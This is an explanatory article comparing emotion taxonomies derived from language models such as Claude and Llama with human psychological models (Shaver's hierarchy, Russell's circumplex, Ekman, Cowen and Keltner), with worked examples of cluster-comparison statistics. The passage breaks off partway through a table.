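# Comparing machine emotion taxonomies with human psychological models of emotion

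## What is compared, and how a match is scored

An emotion taxonomy divides emotion concepts into groups, which may or may not be arranged in levels. Psychologists have built such taxonomies for decades, usually from people's judgements about emotion words. More recently, researchers have begun to build them from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to ask how closely these taxonomies agree with the human ones.

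Most English speakers would group "panic" with "fear" and keep both apart from "rage". At least one language model does roughly the same. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) clustered 171 emotion words by the internal activity associated with each word in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Panicked" fell into a cluster with "afraid", "scared" and "terrified", while "enraged" and "furious" fell into a different one. But the fear cluster had 41 members, including "amazed", "surprised" and "disgusted". Whether this counts as a match depends on which human taxonomy is used and how the comparison is scored.

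### Three forms of taxonomy

Psychologists disagree about how to structure a taxonomy of emotions. The simplest structure is a set of separate groups, in which every word belongs to exactly one group and no two groups are closer than any other two. Lists of basic emotions, such as the one Paul Ekman defended in 1992 as universal, are easy to treat this way.

A hierarchy adds levels, with broad families of emotion at the top and more specific emotions below them. Phillip Shaver and colleagues published the best-known example in 1987, with six broad families: love, joy, surprise, anger, sadness and fear. In a hierarchy, "panic" can be a kind of fear, and two words that share a low branch are closer than two that meet only near the root.

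Dimensional models place each emotion on continuous scales instead of sorting emotions into groups. The scales are most often valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). James Russell's 1980 circumplex arranges emotion words in a circle with these two scales as its axes.

Panic and rage are both unpleasant and highly activated, so they are close together on Russell's axes, but Shaver's hierarchy puts them in different families. A machine model could therefore reproduce the circumplex very well and still fail to distinguish panic from rage. A claim that a machine model organises emotions "like humans" is incomplete unless it names the psychological model used for comparison.

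Researchers can convert one form into another, but they have to make choices to do so. To split a hierarchy into separate groups, they choose a height at which to cut it. To turn positions into groups, they can use a procedure such as k-means, which divides a cloud of points into a chosen number of clusters around their averages. Sofroniew and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the ten-cluster result in full.

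### Where a grouping can be read in a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that might come next. For example, given the text "She heard footsteps behind her in the dark. The emotion in this sentence is", a competent model should assign "fear" a high probability, "panic" a lower one and "rage" a very low one.

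The model processes text through a series of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each piece of text, called the activation. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. If texts about frightened people shift the activations in a common direction, that direction can serve as the model's representation of fear. Researchers find it by averaging the activations over many texts that involve fear and subtracting the average over texts for all the emotions. The result is called an emotion vector. Researchers usually compare two emotion vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposing directions.

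A model acquires these representations in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, mostly written by people. In post-training, the developer adjusts it to behave as an assistant with a particular character. Sofroniew and colleagues think that Claude's emotion concepts come largely from pretraining. Post-training mainly changed how active they were in the assistant's replies, making "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less so. Some resemblance to human taxonomies is therefore likely, because the people who wrote the text already had human emotion concepts.

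Researchers have read groupings from the predicted words, from the activations and from the model's answers to questions.

*Predicted words.* Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama models 5,000 short situations, each followed by the phrase "The emotion in this sentence is". They then recorded the probabilities of 135 emotion words from Shaver's study. Two words count as related if they get high probabilities in the same situations. The method assumes that a word's probability equals the model's estimate that the emotion fits the situation. This is probably not quite true, since a common word like "joy" may get a higher probability simply because it is common.

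*Activations.* This method groups emotions by the similarity of their emotion vectors, or of some other average of activations. The model doesn't have to output any emotion words, but the researcher has to choose which texts to average over and which layer to use.

*Answers.* A model's answers to a questionnaire can also be compared with people's. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude rate their 171 emotion words from 1 to 7 for valence and for arousal, then compared its ratings with published human ratings for the 45 words that both lists contained. The correlations were 0.92 for valence and 0.90 for arousal, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. Answers are the easiest thing to compare with human data because people can answer the same question. But they are hard to interpret, because the model's pretraining data may have included the published ratings or texts that discuss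 them.

Even within one model, the predicted words and the internal representations can give different groupings of emotions. When Okawa and colleagues built trees from the predicted words of the Llama models, the groupings resembled Shaver's. When they applied standard hierarchical clustering to the same models' internal representations, the groupings diverged from the established psychological ones. They took this as a point in favour of their own method. It could equally mean that the internal organisation differs from the one seen in the output, or that the clustering procedure suited the activations poorly.

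### Correlating distances

Groups, trees and dimensions each imply a distance between any two words. With separate groups, the distance is 0 for two words in the same group and 1 otherwise. In a tree, it can be the number of steps from one word to the other, and on continuous dimensions it is ordinary geometric distance. So one way to score a match is to measure the distance between every pair of words in both the human and machine taxonomies, then correlate the two sets of distances. Neuroscientists use the same idea, called representational similarity analysis, to compare patterns of brain activity with models.

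The score depends on how distance is defined. Okawa and colleagues compared their trees with a colour-coded wheel based on Shaver's hierarchy, using the difference in colour between two words as the human distance. When the machine distance was scored as 0 or 1, the correlations were 0.38, 0.64 and 0.51 for Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). When it was the number of steps in the tree, they were 0.55, 0.60 and 0.55.

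### The adjusted Rand index

When both taxonomies are sets of separate groups, the usual score is the adjusted Rand index. In an invented example, people sort six words into three groups: joy with love, anger with rage, and fear with panic. The model also puts joy with love, but it puts the other four words in a single group.

Six words make 15 pairs. For each pair one asks whether people join the two words, and whether the model does.

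| | Model joins the pair | Model separates the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People join the pair | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| People separate the pair | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 15 |

The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the two groupings agree. They agree on the 3 pairs that both join and the 8 that both separate, so the index is 11/15, or 0.73.

That sounds good for a model that cannot tell anger from fear. The trouble is that two unrelated groupings also agree on many pairs, above all on pairs that both keep apart. The adjusted index removes the agreement that chance would produce. People join 3 of the 15 pairs, which is one in five. If the model's 7 joined pairs had nothing to do with the human ones, about a fifth of them, or 1.4, would still coincide with a human pair. The actual overlap is 3. If the two groupings were identical, the overlap would equal the average of the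 two totals, which here is (3 + 7)/2 = 5. The adjusted index is the distance covered from chance towards identity:

(3 − 1.4) / (5 − 1.4) = 0.44

The gap between 0.73 and 0.44 comes from chance agreement, which the plain index counts as a match. The gap can be much wider on longer lists, because the pairs that both groupings separate come to dominate the plain index as the number of items grows (Gates and Ahn, *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, 2017). Okawa and colleagues give the sizes of Shaver's families in their list: 37 words for sadness, 33 for joy, 29 for anger, 17 for fear, 16 for love and 3 for surprise. These 135 words make 9,045 pairs, of which the families join only 1,859. A useless taxonomy that put each word in its own group would agree with Shaver on all the remaining pairs, so its plain Rand index would be 0.79, although its adjusted index would be exactly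 0.

An adjusted score of 1 means the groupings are identical, 0 means they agree as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means they agree less than that. Scores between 0 and 1 are harder to interpret. In the six-word example, the model scores 0.44 even though it has recovered only the difference between pleasant and unpleasant words. On the full list, a two-group taxonomy that counts love and joy as pleasant and everything else as unpleasant scores about 0.37 against Shaver's six families. An adjusted score near these values is therefore weak evidence that a model has recovered the families rather than valence alone.

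Small families also have little effect on the score. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) shows that the adjusted Rand index is a weighted average of scores for the individual groups, in which large groups count most. In Shaver's list, sadness supplies 666 of the joined pairs and surprise supplies 3. A model that reproduced the other five families perfectly but had no surprise family, and put one surprise word each in joy, sadness and fear, would still score 0.97. Finding out which families agree therefore requires comparing them one by one.

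The score also depends on how chance is defined. In the standard version of the index, chance means random groupings with the same group sizes as the real ones. Gates and Ahn object that this often misdescribes the method that produced the groups. K-means, for instance, fixes the number of clusters but not their sizes, and Claude's ten clusters ranged from 2 words to 41. Gates and Ahn derive alternatives, including versions that hold the reference taxonomy fixed and vary only the other grouping, which suits a comparison with a human standard. For the same two groupings in the six-word example, their formulas give 0.46 if chance means a random division into two groups, and 0.25 if it means a random division into any number of groups.

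### The permutation test

A score also needs a test of whether it could have arisen by chance. The usual formulas for this treat each pair of words as a separate observation, but the pairs overlap. If a model misplaces "panic", the error affects panic–fear, panic–rage, panic–joy and every other pair that contains the word. With 135 words, each word appears in 134 of the 9,045 pairs, so the pairs carry far less information than 9,045 independent observations would. If they were treated as independent, a correlation as small as 0.035 would look significant at the 0.001 level.

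The remedy is a permutation test, which keeps the structure of both taxonomies, shuffles the words among the positions in one of them, and recomputes the score. Repeating this many times shows what scores arise when the words have no real connection with their positions. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one. Because each shuffle moves whole words, it preserves the overlap among pairs. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of brain activity in sighted and blind people, gives this reason for the procedure and uses 10,000 shuffles.

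The six-word example is small enough to work out every case. There are 15 ways to choose the two words that the model sets apart from the other four. In 3 of them, the two words are one of the human pairs and the overlap is 3, as observed. In the other 12, the overlap is only 1. (The average over all 15 is 1.4, the chance figure used above.) A match this good turns up in 3 cases out of 15, so shuffling gives a p-value of 0.20, which is not significant. The ordinary test would wrongly suggest that the match is significant. The correlation between the human and machine distances is 0.53, and the textbook formula for 15 independent observations gives a p-value of about 0.04, which most journals would accept.

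Studies of a single model often have only the words to shuffle. Brain researchers with few participants have the same difficulty. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes a data set from four people, too few to represent the population, and its software randomises the stimulus labels instead. To test whether one candidate model fits better than another, the toolbox repeatedly redraws the set of stimuli, with repeats allowed, and compares the candidates on each draw. A claim that the 70-billion-parameter Llama (0.64) matches people better than the 405-billion one (0.51) would need a similar test.

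Okawa and colleagues report p < 0.001 for all their correlations and describe no permutation test. Correlations of 0.38 to 0.64 over so many words would very likely remain significant under one, though the stated p-values should not be given much weight. Even a proper test would rule out only chance as an explanation for the match. A model that had learned only valence would easily pass it on a list this long.

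### Having a concept and having a feeling

All these scores concern emotion concepts, so neither a high nor a low score shows whether a model feels anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues distinguish several facets of human emotion: the concept of an emotion, the behaviour that expresses it, its basis in the brain, its bodily effects and the experience itself. They study the concept and its influence on behaviour, and state that their work leaves the question of experience open. Their results also show how much representing an emotion can differ from feeling it. The same emotion vectors become active for the assistant, the user and fictional characters. In one test, a user says they feel great after a dose of Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, activity along the "terrified" vector increased,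 although nobody in the conversation claims to be terrified. They interpret the change on the user's message as the model's assessment of the situation.

A comparison from outside psychology supports the same point. Okawa and colleagues applied their tree-building method to 126 words for wine aromas, and the groups it produced from Llama's predicted words lined up with a standard aroma wheel. Llama has no sense of smell, but it had learned from text how people who can smell arrange their vocabulary.

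The human models also largely describe concepts. The hierarchy in Shaver and colleagues' 1987 paper, *Emotion knowledge*, describes how people understand emotions and the words for them. The emotions themselves may or may not be organised the same way.

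## Human models of emotion and how far people agree on them

Psychologists built the standard models of emotion from different kinds of material. Some asked people to sort words, others showed them film clips or photographs of faces, and one famous diagram is based mainly on theory. The material limits what a model can contain. For example, a taxonomy made from photographs of faces is unlikely to have a group for loneliness, because loneliness has no well-known facial expression.

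### The card sort behind Shaver's hierarchy

Phillip Shaver, Judith Schwartz, Donald Kirson and Cary O'Connor based their 1987 study on the prototype theory of the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. Rosch argued that most everyday categories have no strict definition, and that people recognise a bird, for example, by its resemblance to a typical bird. She also distinguished broad categories (animal), middle or "basic" ones (bird, dog) and narrow ones (parrot, penguin). People make most everyday distinctions at the basic level, and children tend to learn basic-level words first. Shaver's group wanted to know whether emotion words have a basic level too.

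Alonso-Arbiol, Shaver and colleagues (2006) repeated Shaver's card-sorting procedure in the Basque Country and describe it in *Structure of the Basque emotion lexicon*. Shaver's group first compiled a long list of possible emotion names, trying not to favour any theory. American students rated how good an example of an emotion each word was, and the researchers typed the 135 highest-rated words onto cards. A second group of students sorted the cards into piles of similar emotions, making as many piles as they liked, of any size.

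For each pair of words, the researchers counted how many students put both in the same pile. If 80 students put "panic" with "terror" and only 5 put it with "rage", panic is much closer to terror than to rage. The cluster analysis starts with 135 separate words and merges the closest two. It then keeps merging whichever two groups are closest on average until one group contains everything, and the record of these merges is the tree.

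At the top, the tree divides into positive and negative emotions. The positive side contains love, joy (which Alonso-Arbiol and colleagues call "happiness") and a very small surprise family. The negative side contains anger, fear and sadness. The families are broader than their names suggest. Anger includes disgust, contempt, envy and jealousy. Sadness includes guilt, shame, embarrassment and loneliness, which is partly why it has 28% of the words. Love includes lust and longing, and joy includes relief, hope and pride.

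Surprise has only three words (amazement, astonishment and surprise), or 2% of the list. Shaver's group named love, joy, anger, sadness and fear as basic concepts and added surprise with a "perhaps". They described the typical course of an emotional episode only for the other five.

The number of families also depends on where one cuts the tree. Below the families, Alonso-Arbiol and colleagues list 22 subgroups, such as "disgust, revulsion, contempt" within anger. If surprise counts as a 23rd, the subgroups have an adjusted Rand index of only 0.43 against the six families, although both groupings come from the same students' card sorts. A machine taxonomy with about twenty clusters could therefore match the subgroups perfectly and still get a mediocre score against the families.

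Anyone can redraw such a tree as a wheel, with the families as sectors and their subgroups further out. Okawa and colleagues compared the Llama models with a colour-coded wheel of this kind. But a tree shows only which branches join, so the two branches at any fork can swap sides without changing it. The wheel may therefore place two families side by side that the students did not consider especially similar. If the colours follow the order around the wheel, a score based on colour differences partly reflects how someone chose to draw the wheel.

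### Russell's circle

James Russell recalled in Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino* (2016) that he first drew his circular model of emotion on a chalkboard as an undergraduate research assistant. He worked only from intuition, and wanted an alternative to an unwieldy list of hundreds of emotions. In *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980), he tested the model on 28 words and phrases, including "happy", "afraid", "at ease", "bored" and "sleepy".

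In the first test, 36 students at the University of British Columbia placed each word in one of eight categories, such as excitement, distress and contentment. They then arranged the eight category names around a circle, with opposites facing each other. Ten students produced exactly the order Russell had predicted. The median correlation between a student's arrangement and the prediction was 0.80, though the lowest was 0.19. This test could show that a circle makes sense to people, but it could hardly have shown that another shape was better, since Russell had told the students to make a circle.

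The second test avoided this weakness. Thirty-four students who had never taken a psychology course sorted the words into 4 groups, then 7, 10 and 13. Russell scored each pair of words by how often they shared a group, giving more weight to the finer sorts. He then used multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together as points in a space. The misfit between the points and the data, known as stress, was 0.288 in one dimension and 0.073 in two. A third dimension reduced it only to 0.053, so Russell chose two. The words again formed a rough circle, with pleasant words on one side and words for highly activated states at the top.

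For the third layout, he plotted the words according to people's direct ratings of their pleasantness and arousal. The three layouts were nearly identical, with each accounting for 94–95% of the variance in any other.

Russell also asked 343 students how well 518 adjectives, including most of the original words, described their feelings that day. In the ratings of the 28 words he analysed, two components explained 45.8% of the variance, and three more added 13.1%. He reasonably treated the first two as the main structure. But in the five-component version, "angry" and "annoyed" formed one component, while "alarmed", "astonished" and "afraid" loaded together on another. The students' ratings therefore still separated anger from fear, a distinction the circle loses by placing the two side by side.

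Barrett and Russell (1999) later argued in *The Structure of Current Affect* that two dimensions are needed to describe affect, the general tone of a feeling. A person can know that a feeling is tense and unpleasant without knowing whether it is anger or fear, so the circle does not have to conflict with a list of emotion families.

Russell's words also differ from Shaver's in ways that affect the result. His 28 include "tired", "sleepy" and "droopy", which supply the low end of the arousal scale, but no word for love, shame or disgust. Shaver's 135 include no word for calm, tiredness or boredom. Alonso-Arbiol and colleagues warn that researchers who choose words with a theory in mind may find the structure they expected, citing a later circumplex study by Russell's group as one example. Testing a machine model only on Shaver's words can reveal little of the low-arousal half of Russell's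 circle.

Later researchers often found that ratings formed a V rather than a circle, especially when people rated large sets of words or pictures. People tend to rate neutral items as calm, and arousal ratings rise as items become more pleasant or more unpleasant. In 2013, Peter Kuppens and colleagues, including Russell and Barrett, examined people's reports of their own feelings and found a V that was weak on average and varied greatly from person to person. Evidence for the two axes has been more consistent than evidence for any particular shape.

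### Faces, wheels and appraisals

Paul Ekman's list of basic emotions is based on facial expressions and usually has six entries: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. In a study published in 1971, he and Wallace Friesen worked with people in New Guinea who had seen few films or magazines from the outside world. They told each person a short story, such as one about a friend's arrival, and asked which of a few photographs showed the expression that fit the story. People mostly chose the face that Americans would choose, but many failed to tell fear from surprise.

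The experimenters chose the categories instead of deriving them by clustering, and the results show how well people could apply them. *Universal Development of Emotion Categories in Natural Language* (Hupka, Lenton and Hutchison, 1999) cites recognition rates of between 62% and 95% for faces, depending on the emotion and the culture, and about 50% for voices. These figures support the claim that some expressions are widely recognisable, but they don't show that there are exactly six, or that people would sort words in the same way.

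Ekman's and Shaver's lists of six emotions share anger, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness (or joy), but Ekman's has disgust where Shaver's has love. A model with a clear disgust group would match Ekman's list but not the grouping by Shaver's students, who put disgust under anger.

Robert Plutchik's wheel, published in 1980, looks like some drawings of Shaver's tree but comes from a theory of what emotions do for an animal's survival. Plutchik proposed eight primary emotions in four pairs of opposites: joy and sadness, acceptance (later "trust") and disgust, fear and anger, surprise and anticipation. Neighbouring emotions combine into further ones, and intensity rises towards the centre. The order of emotions around the wheel is part of the theory, unlike the order of branches in a tree. Russell mentions data in favour of Plutchik's arrangement and calls it similar, though not identical,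 to his own. Fear and anger are opposites in Plutchik's wheel but close neighbours in Russell's circle. This difference matters a good deal for scoring because no model could match both on that pair.

Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth set out to explain such pairs in 1985. They proposed that emotions differ according to a person's appraisal of the situation, and asked people to recall an experience of each of 15 emotions and rate it on a set of appraisal questions. A principal-components analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales behind many correlated ratings, yielded six dimensions:

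- pleasantness
- anticipated effort
- certainty about what is happening
- attention, or the wish to attend to the situation as opposed to shutting it out
- responsibility, from oneself to other people
- situational control, or how far circumstances are in charge

Anger and fear are both unpleasant, but anger usually comes with the view that another person is responsible, and fear with uncertainty about what will happen. Guilt is also unpleasant, but the person feeling it holds themselves responsible. Appraisals like these distinguish emotions in ways that valence and arousal do not, without requiring emotions to fall into separate groups. They are also easy to turn into a questionnaire, and later researchers have used such questionnaires to test language models.

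### Twenty-seven varieties of experience

Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner returned to describing emotion in categories in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients* (2017), using far more stimuli than earlier studies. They collected 2,185 short videos and had 853 English-speaking Americans report how the videos made them feel. One group chose from 34 emotion terms, such as "awe" and "horror". Another rated the videos on 14 scales, including valence, arousal and effort, and a third picked labels from a database of 600 terms. Each person saw only a sample of the videos, and 9 to 17 people judged each video.

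Cowen and Keltner counted the distinct kinds of emotional experience by looking for patterns of response on which different people reliably agreed. Awe, for example, counts as a separate dimension if both halves of a split group of raters report it for the same videos and no other term accounts for their agreement. Using this method, canonical correlation analysis, they found at least 27 dimensions.

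The "categories" in the title of Cowen and Keltner's video study are easy to misread as clusters. In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) maintain that they found 27 dimensions, and that the videos were neither neatly clustered nor evenly spread. Many videos fell between categories, along gradients that run from anxiety through fear and horror to disgust, or from calmness through aesthetic appreciation to awe. Researchers therefore misread the study if they sort a model's emotion words into 27 separate groups to compare with it.

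They also tested whether the scales could replace the categories. The category judgements largely captured the information in the 14 scales, but the scales left much of the variation in the categories unexplained. This is evidence against reducing emotional experience to valence, arousal and a few similar dimensions.

The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett and three co-authors (2018) dispute how much of this Cowen and Keltner discovered. They argue that people who can only answer yes or no to 34 named emotions will produce data that fit named emotions, and that the analysis only confirms this. They would have preferred graded ratings for every term and a more open-ended analysis. They also point out that averaging over raters hides how much individuals differ. Cowen and Keltner reply that their method does not take the number of dimensions as an input, and that the conventional alternative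 would miss a category such as awe, which people report reliably but which overlaps little with any other.

Cowen and Keltner seem to be right on the narrow statistical point, since nothing in the method fixes the answer at 27. But Barrett's worry about preconceptions still has some force. Judgements made with 34 terms could not have revealed more than 34 dimensions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which reuses the videos, reports that the original collectors found them by searching the internet for phrases and situations related to those same 34 categories. The free-choice group's responses partly address this concern, but that group watched the same videos. Twenty-seven is best read as the number of differences that Americans could reliably report within this collection.

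### The card sort in other languages

Shaver and colleagues repeated the card sort in Indonesia, Beijing and the Basque Country without translating the American words. In Indonesia, native speakers chose words from a dictionary without regard to the English list. The Basque team had 104 adults rate 298 nouns for how certainly each one named an emotion. The team then dropped the words that many people did not know and gave the best 124 of the rest to 102 students to sort.

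All four sorts divided the words into positive and negative at the top level and had families for anger, fear, sadness and happiness. The rest of the American tree was less consistent.

| | American English | Indonesian | Chinese (Beijing) | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words sorted | 135 | 124 | 110 | 124 |
| Surprise | Family of three words | Below the cut-off, so not sorted | No family reported | Small separate group |
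| Love | Separate family | Separate family | A few words within happiness, plus a negative "sad love" family | Separate family |
| Shame | Within sadness | Within sadness | Separate family | Within fear |

Surprise is absent from the Indonesian results because speakers did not rate the word highly enough as the name of an emotion for it to be sorted. Whether a language has a surprise family may therefore depend on a threshold that the researchers set before the sorting began.

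Love is a separate family in three of the four languages. In Beijing, speakers grouped the words for liking, admiration and fascination with happiness, while unrequited love and nostalgia formed a separate negative family. Basque speakers grouped *lotsa*, their word for shame, with fear, whereas Americans grouped "shame" with guilt and regret under sadness. Pride is in the joy family in the American tree, but the Basque *harrotasuna*, which also covers arrogance, is in the anger family. Disgust is more consistent, as both Basque words for it are in the anger family, where the American tree also puts it.

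The Basque sorting task also produced a few local groups, including one for attachment to the Basque language and nation, because raters in the first stage considered such attachments good examples of emotions.

Basque is a useful test because it has no known relatives. Alonso-Arbiol and colleagues found several words without Romance roots in every major family of emotion words, and took this as evidence that the families did not simply spread from neighbouring languages. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because old words can acquire new meanings, and Basque students today all speak Spanish too, which may well influence how they sort Basque words.

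In *Structure of the Indonesian emotion lexicon*, Shaver and colleagues (2001) reported love and happiness as separate families. *Cognitive structure of emotion terms in Indonesia and The Netherlands* (2002) described similar sorting tasks with 120 words in each country. Both the Indonesian and the Dutch data gave only four clusters (positive emotion, sadness, fear and anger), with love and joy no longer separate. So two studies in the same country can differ on whether a division appears, probably because of differences in the word list or in where the researchers cut the cluster tree.

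Individual words matched better in the Dutch–Indonesian comparison, where 42 of 50 pairs that dictionaries treat as translations had equivalent positions in the two countries. Both sets of data also required dominance, or how powerful or in control a person feels, as a third dimension besides valence and arousal. Anger usually rates high on dominance and fear low, so this dimension separates two emotions that Russell's circle puts together. Russell knew of the third dimension from his own earlier work but thought it described the causes or consequences of an emotion more than the emotion itself.

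Another way to measure agreement is to divide up the variation in people's judgements. Hupka and colleagues describe a study in which Americans and Japanese judged the similarity of 15 emotion terms. The two groups shared 66% of the variation, and only 6% was specific to one culture. Another 9% was specific to individuals, and 19% was measurement error. The shared portion is high, but 15 common words are an easy test because they leave out most of the finer distinctions on which the card sorts disagree.

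### Evidence from lists, dictionaries and shared words

Nico Frijda and colleagues studied which emotions people think of unprompted, which card sorts don't show. They asked people in 11 countries to write down as many emotions as they could in five minutes. Alonso-Arbiol and colleagues compared the 12 most common answers with the 12 highest-rated words from the card studies. Words for happiness and sadness appeared in every country's top 12, and words for love, anger and fear in nearly every one. Surprise, shame, disgust and pride appeared in only a few.

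Hupka and colleagues used dictionaries to check whether each language in a worldwide sample had at least one word for each of the 25 subgroups they counted in Shaver's tree. They reasoned that if nearly all languages have a word for one kind of emotion and few have a word for another, the first probably got its name earlier. In the order they inferred, anger and guilt came first, followed by adoration (in the love family), alarm (fear), amusement (joy) and depression (sadness). Surprise was in none of the first four stages.

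The early position of guilt is interesting because Shaver's students put guilt and shame in the same subgroup. Nearly every language seems to have a word for this kind of feeling, but speakers disagree about which family it belongs to, so a concept can be widespread without having a fixed place in a taxonomy.

The dictionary method is biased because it starts from English categories and counts a single equivalent word as a match. It could not have found a category that English lacks, and it does not show how finely a language divides a category. Hupka and colleagues note, for example, that Cree has about 30 verbs for anger with different causes, such as an insult or an offensive sight.

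In 2019, Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published a larger and less English-centred study, covering about 2,500 languages. They looked for words that name two concepts. If many languages use the same word for grief and regret, for example, speakers probably see the two as related. The researchers used these shared words to build a network of emotion concepts for each language family, then compared the networks.

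The networks differed considerably. The Jakarta Post's *What is love?* (2019) reports that surprise was close to fear in Austronesian languages, the family that includes Indonesian, but close to hope and wanting in the Tai-Kadai languages of southeast Asia and southern China. Anxiety was close to anger in Indo-European languages, but closer to grief and regret in Austroasiatic ones. Pride was linked to positive emotions in some cultures and negative ones in others, which fits the Basque result. Still, Jackson and colleagues found that valence and activation were the main features separating emotions in every language family.

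The link between anxiety and anger needs some caution, because English is an Indo-European language and yet Shaver's students sorted anxiety with fear. Shared words may preserve old associations that speakers no longer make, and a network for a whole language family does not describe every language in it. Jackson's results are better evidence about which distinctions recur around the world than about how a particular population would sort a list of words.

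Human models of emotion help in interpreting machine results. Sofroniew and colleagues found "amazed" and "surprised" in Claude's fear cluster. This grouping is a mistake by the standard of the American tree of emotion words, but Austronesian languages also link surprise with fear, and Ekman's participants in New Guinea often confused fearful and surprised faces.

### Do emotion categories have fixed boundaries?

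This evidence concerns how people group words, and psychologists disagree about what the groups represent. Basic-emotion theorists hold that at least some emotions are distinct biological types. Barrett and Lida call this a typological view, which assumes that a universal taxonomy exists and leads researchers to look for the features that define each type. They count Ekman, Cowen, Keltner and some appraisal theorists among its proponents. Barrett herself is a constructionist. She holds that the brain assembles each episode of emotion from more general ingredients, and that emotion categories are concepts people use to make sense of the result.

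Barrett's argument starts from variation within an emotion category. Anger can be unpleasant or pleasant, and an angry person may prepare to attack or feel defeated. Barrett and colleagues cite reviews of facial movements, bodily changes and brain activity in which episodes of the same emotion vary a great deal, and episodes of different emotions often resemble each other. If that is right, no feature or fixed set of features marks an episode as anger. Episodes of anger are alike in the purpose they serve for the person, and may have little else in common.

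Barrett compares emotion categories with species as Darwin understood them. A species is a population of varied individuals, and its typical member is a statistical summary that need not match any real animal. Similarly, the "prototype" of anger is an average over many different episodes. A taxonomy of such averages can describe fairly well how people use words without revealing anything about types in nature.

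Basic-emotion theorists have replied in several ways. In 1992 Ekman described each basic emotion as a family of related states, and he had long held that cultures teach people when to show or hide an expression. On this view, some variation is expected, and the question is whether anything stays constant despite it. Cowen and Keltner have moved further from the older theory. They accept gradients between emotions and reject the idea that categories must form clusters, but they maintain that categories such as awe carry information that general ingredients like valence and arousal cannot supply, which constructionists need to explain.

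Some anthropologists also argue that emotion words belong to local ways of describing social life and have no true equivalents elsewhere. Hupka and colleagues cite an ethnographer's report that Tahitians describe themselves as ill, troubled or tired in situations where a Westerner would speak of sadness. If so, even sadness, one of the most stable families, may not be universal. Hupka and colleagues answer that such reports are impressions from individual observers, and that quantitative studies have mostly found similar meanings across languages. This reply is fair but limited, because most of those studies used university students in countries with mass media.

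Card sorts cannot settle this argument because both sides can explain the results. A basic-emotion theorist can say that people have separate words for anger and fear because the two emotions are separate things, while a constructionist can say that people learned the distinction from other speakers. The constructionist explanation also fits a language model, so a model that reproduces Shaver's families is not evidence for either side.

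The dispute affects scoring because separate groups allow each word only one place, while evidence from Barrett and from Cowen and Keltner suggests that many cases lie between categories. Russell's students also placed the same word in different categories, mostly neighbouring ones. When a model and a human taxonomy assign a borderline word such as "shock" to different families, the adjusted Rand index penalises this as heavily as confusing "shock" with "bliss". Measures based on graded distances penalise near misses less and are probably more accurate for emotion words.

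### Which groupings can serve as a standard

The division into positive and negative is the safest human standard, but also the easiest to meet. It was the top-level split in every card sort and recurred across language families in Jackson's study. Arousal is nearly as well supported as a dimension, if the word list includes calm and tired states.

Anger, fear and sadness are the best-supported families. They appeared in all four of Shaver's sorts and in the Dutch one, and they dominate the lists that people write from memory. Telling them apart is also a harder test for a model than judging valence, because all three are unpleasant. Joy is stable too, but its border with love varies between sorts. A model that merges joy and love agrees with the Dutch sort and one of the two Indonesian ones, so merging them should count as a minor disagreement at most.

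People agree that surprise, shame, disgust and pride exist, but they disagree about where these words belong among other emotion words. A model's placement of them should therefore not be used to judge whether it is human-like. A researcher can still test whether a model places shame where Americans do, as long as the conclusion is limited to Americans.

These differences limit how high a model's score can usefully go. Regrouping Shaver's 135 words into the four clusters of the Dutch and Indonesian study, with surprise counted as positive, gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.80 against Shaver's six families. A model that scored 0.80 would be about as close to Shaver's students as one reasonable human taxonomy is to another, and a higher score would mostly reflect a closer match to the American version.

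Even the 0.80 figure is based on averages over many people. Individual Basque students sorted the same 124 cards into anywhere from 3 to 42 piles, with a mean of about 18. Most of them would probably score far below 0.80 against their own group's five large families. A language model that produces only one grouping is more comparable to one of these students than to the whole group, but if its grouping comes from thousands of texts by different writers, the group average is the fairer comparison.

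## Emotion trees built from predicted words

Okawa and colleagues build an emotion tree from predicted words, using a rule that decides which of Shaver's 135 words belong under which others. The rule differs from the cluster analysis behind Shaver's tree, and it affects how to interpret most of their results.

### From probabilities to a tree

The researchers generated the 5,000 sentences with OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompting it for emotions "as diverse as possible". For each sentence, they kept the 100 emotion words to which the model under study assigned the highest probability after "The emotion in this sentence is". The resulting table, Y, has a row for every sentence and a column for every emotion word.

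They then computed the matrix C = YᵀY, which has one entry for every pair of words. Each entry is the product of the two words' probabilities for a sentence, summed over all sentences. It is large if both words have a high probability for many of the same sentences.

If two answers are drawn at random from the model for the same sentence, the product for that sentence is the chance that the first is "optimism" and the second is "joy". Dividing the matrix entry for optimism and joy by the total of optimism's row gives the chance that the second answer is "joy" when the first is "optimism", counting only answers on the list. Okawa and colleagues treat this as the probability of joy given optimism.

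Word *a* becomes a child of word *b* if two conditions hold:

- The probability of *b* given *a* is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.3.
- The probability of *b* given *a* is higher than the probability of *a* given *b*.

Here is an invented example with three sentences and three words.

| Sentence | Joy | Optimism | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think the new job will work out." | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
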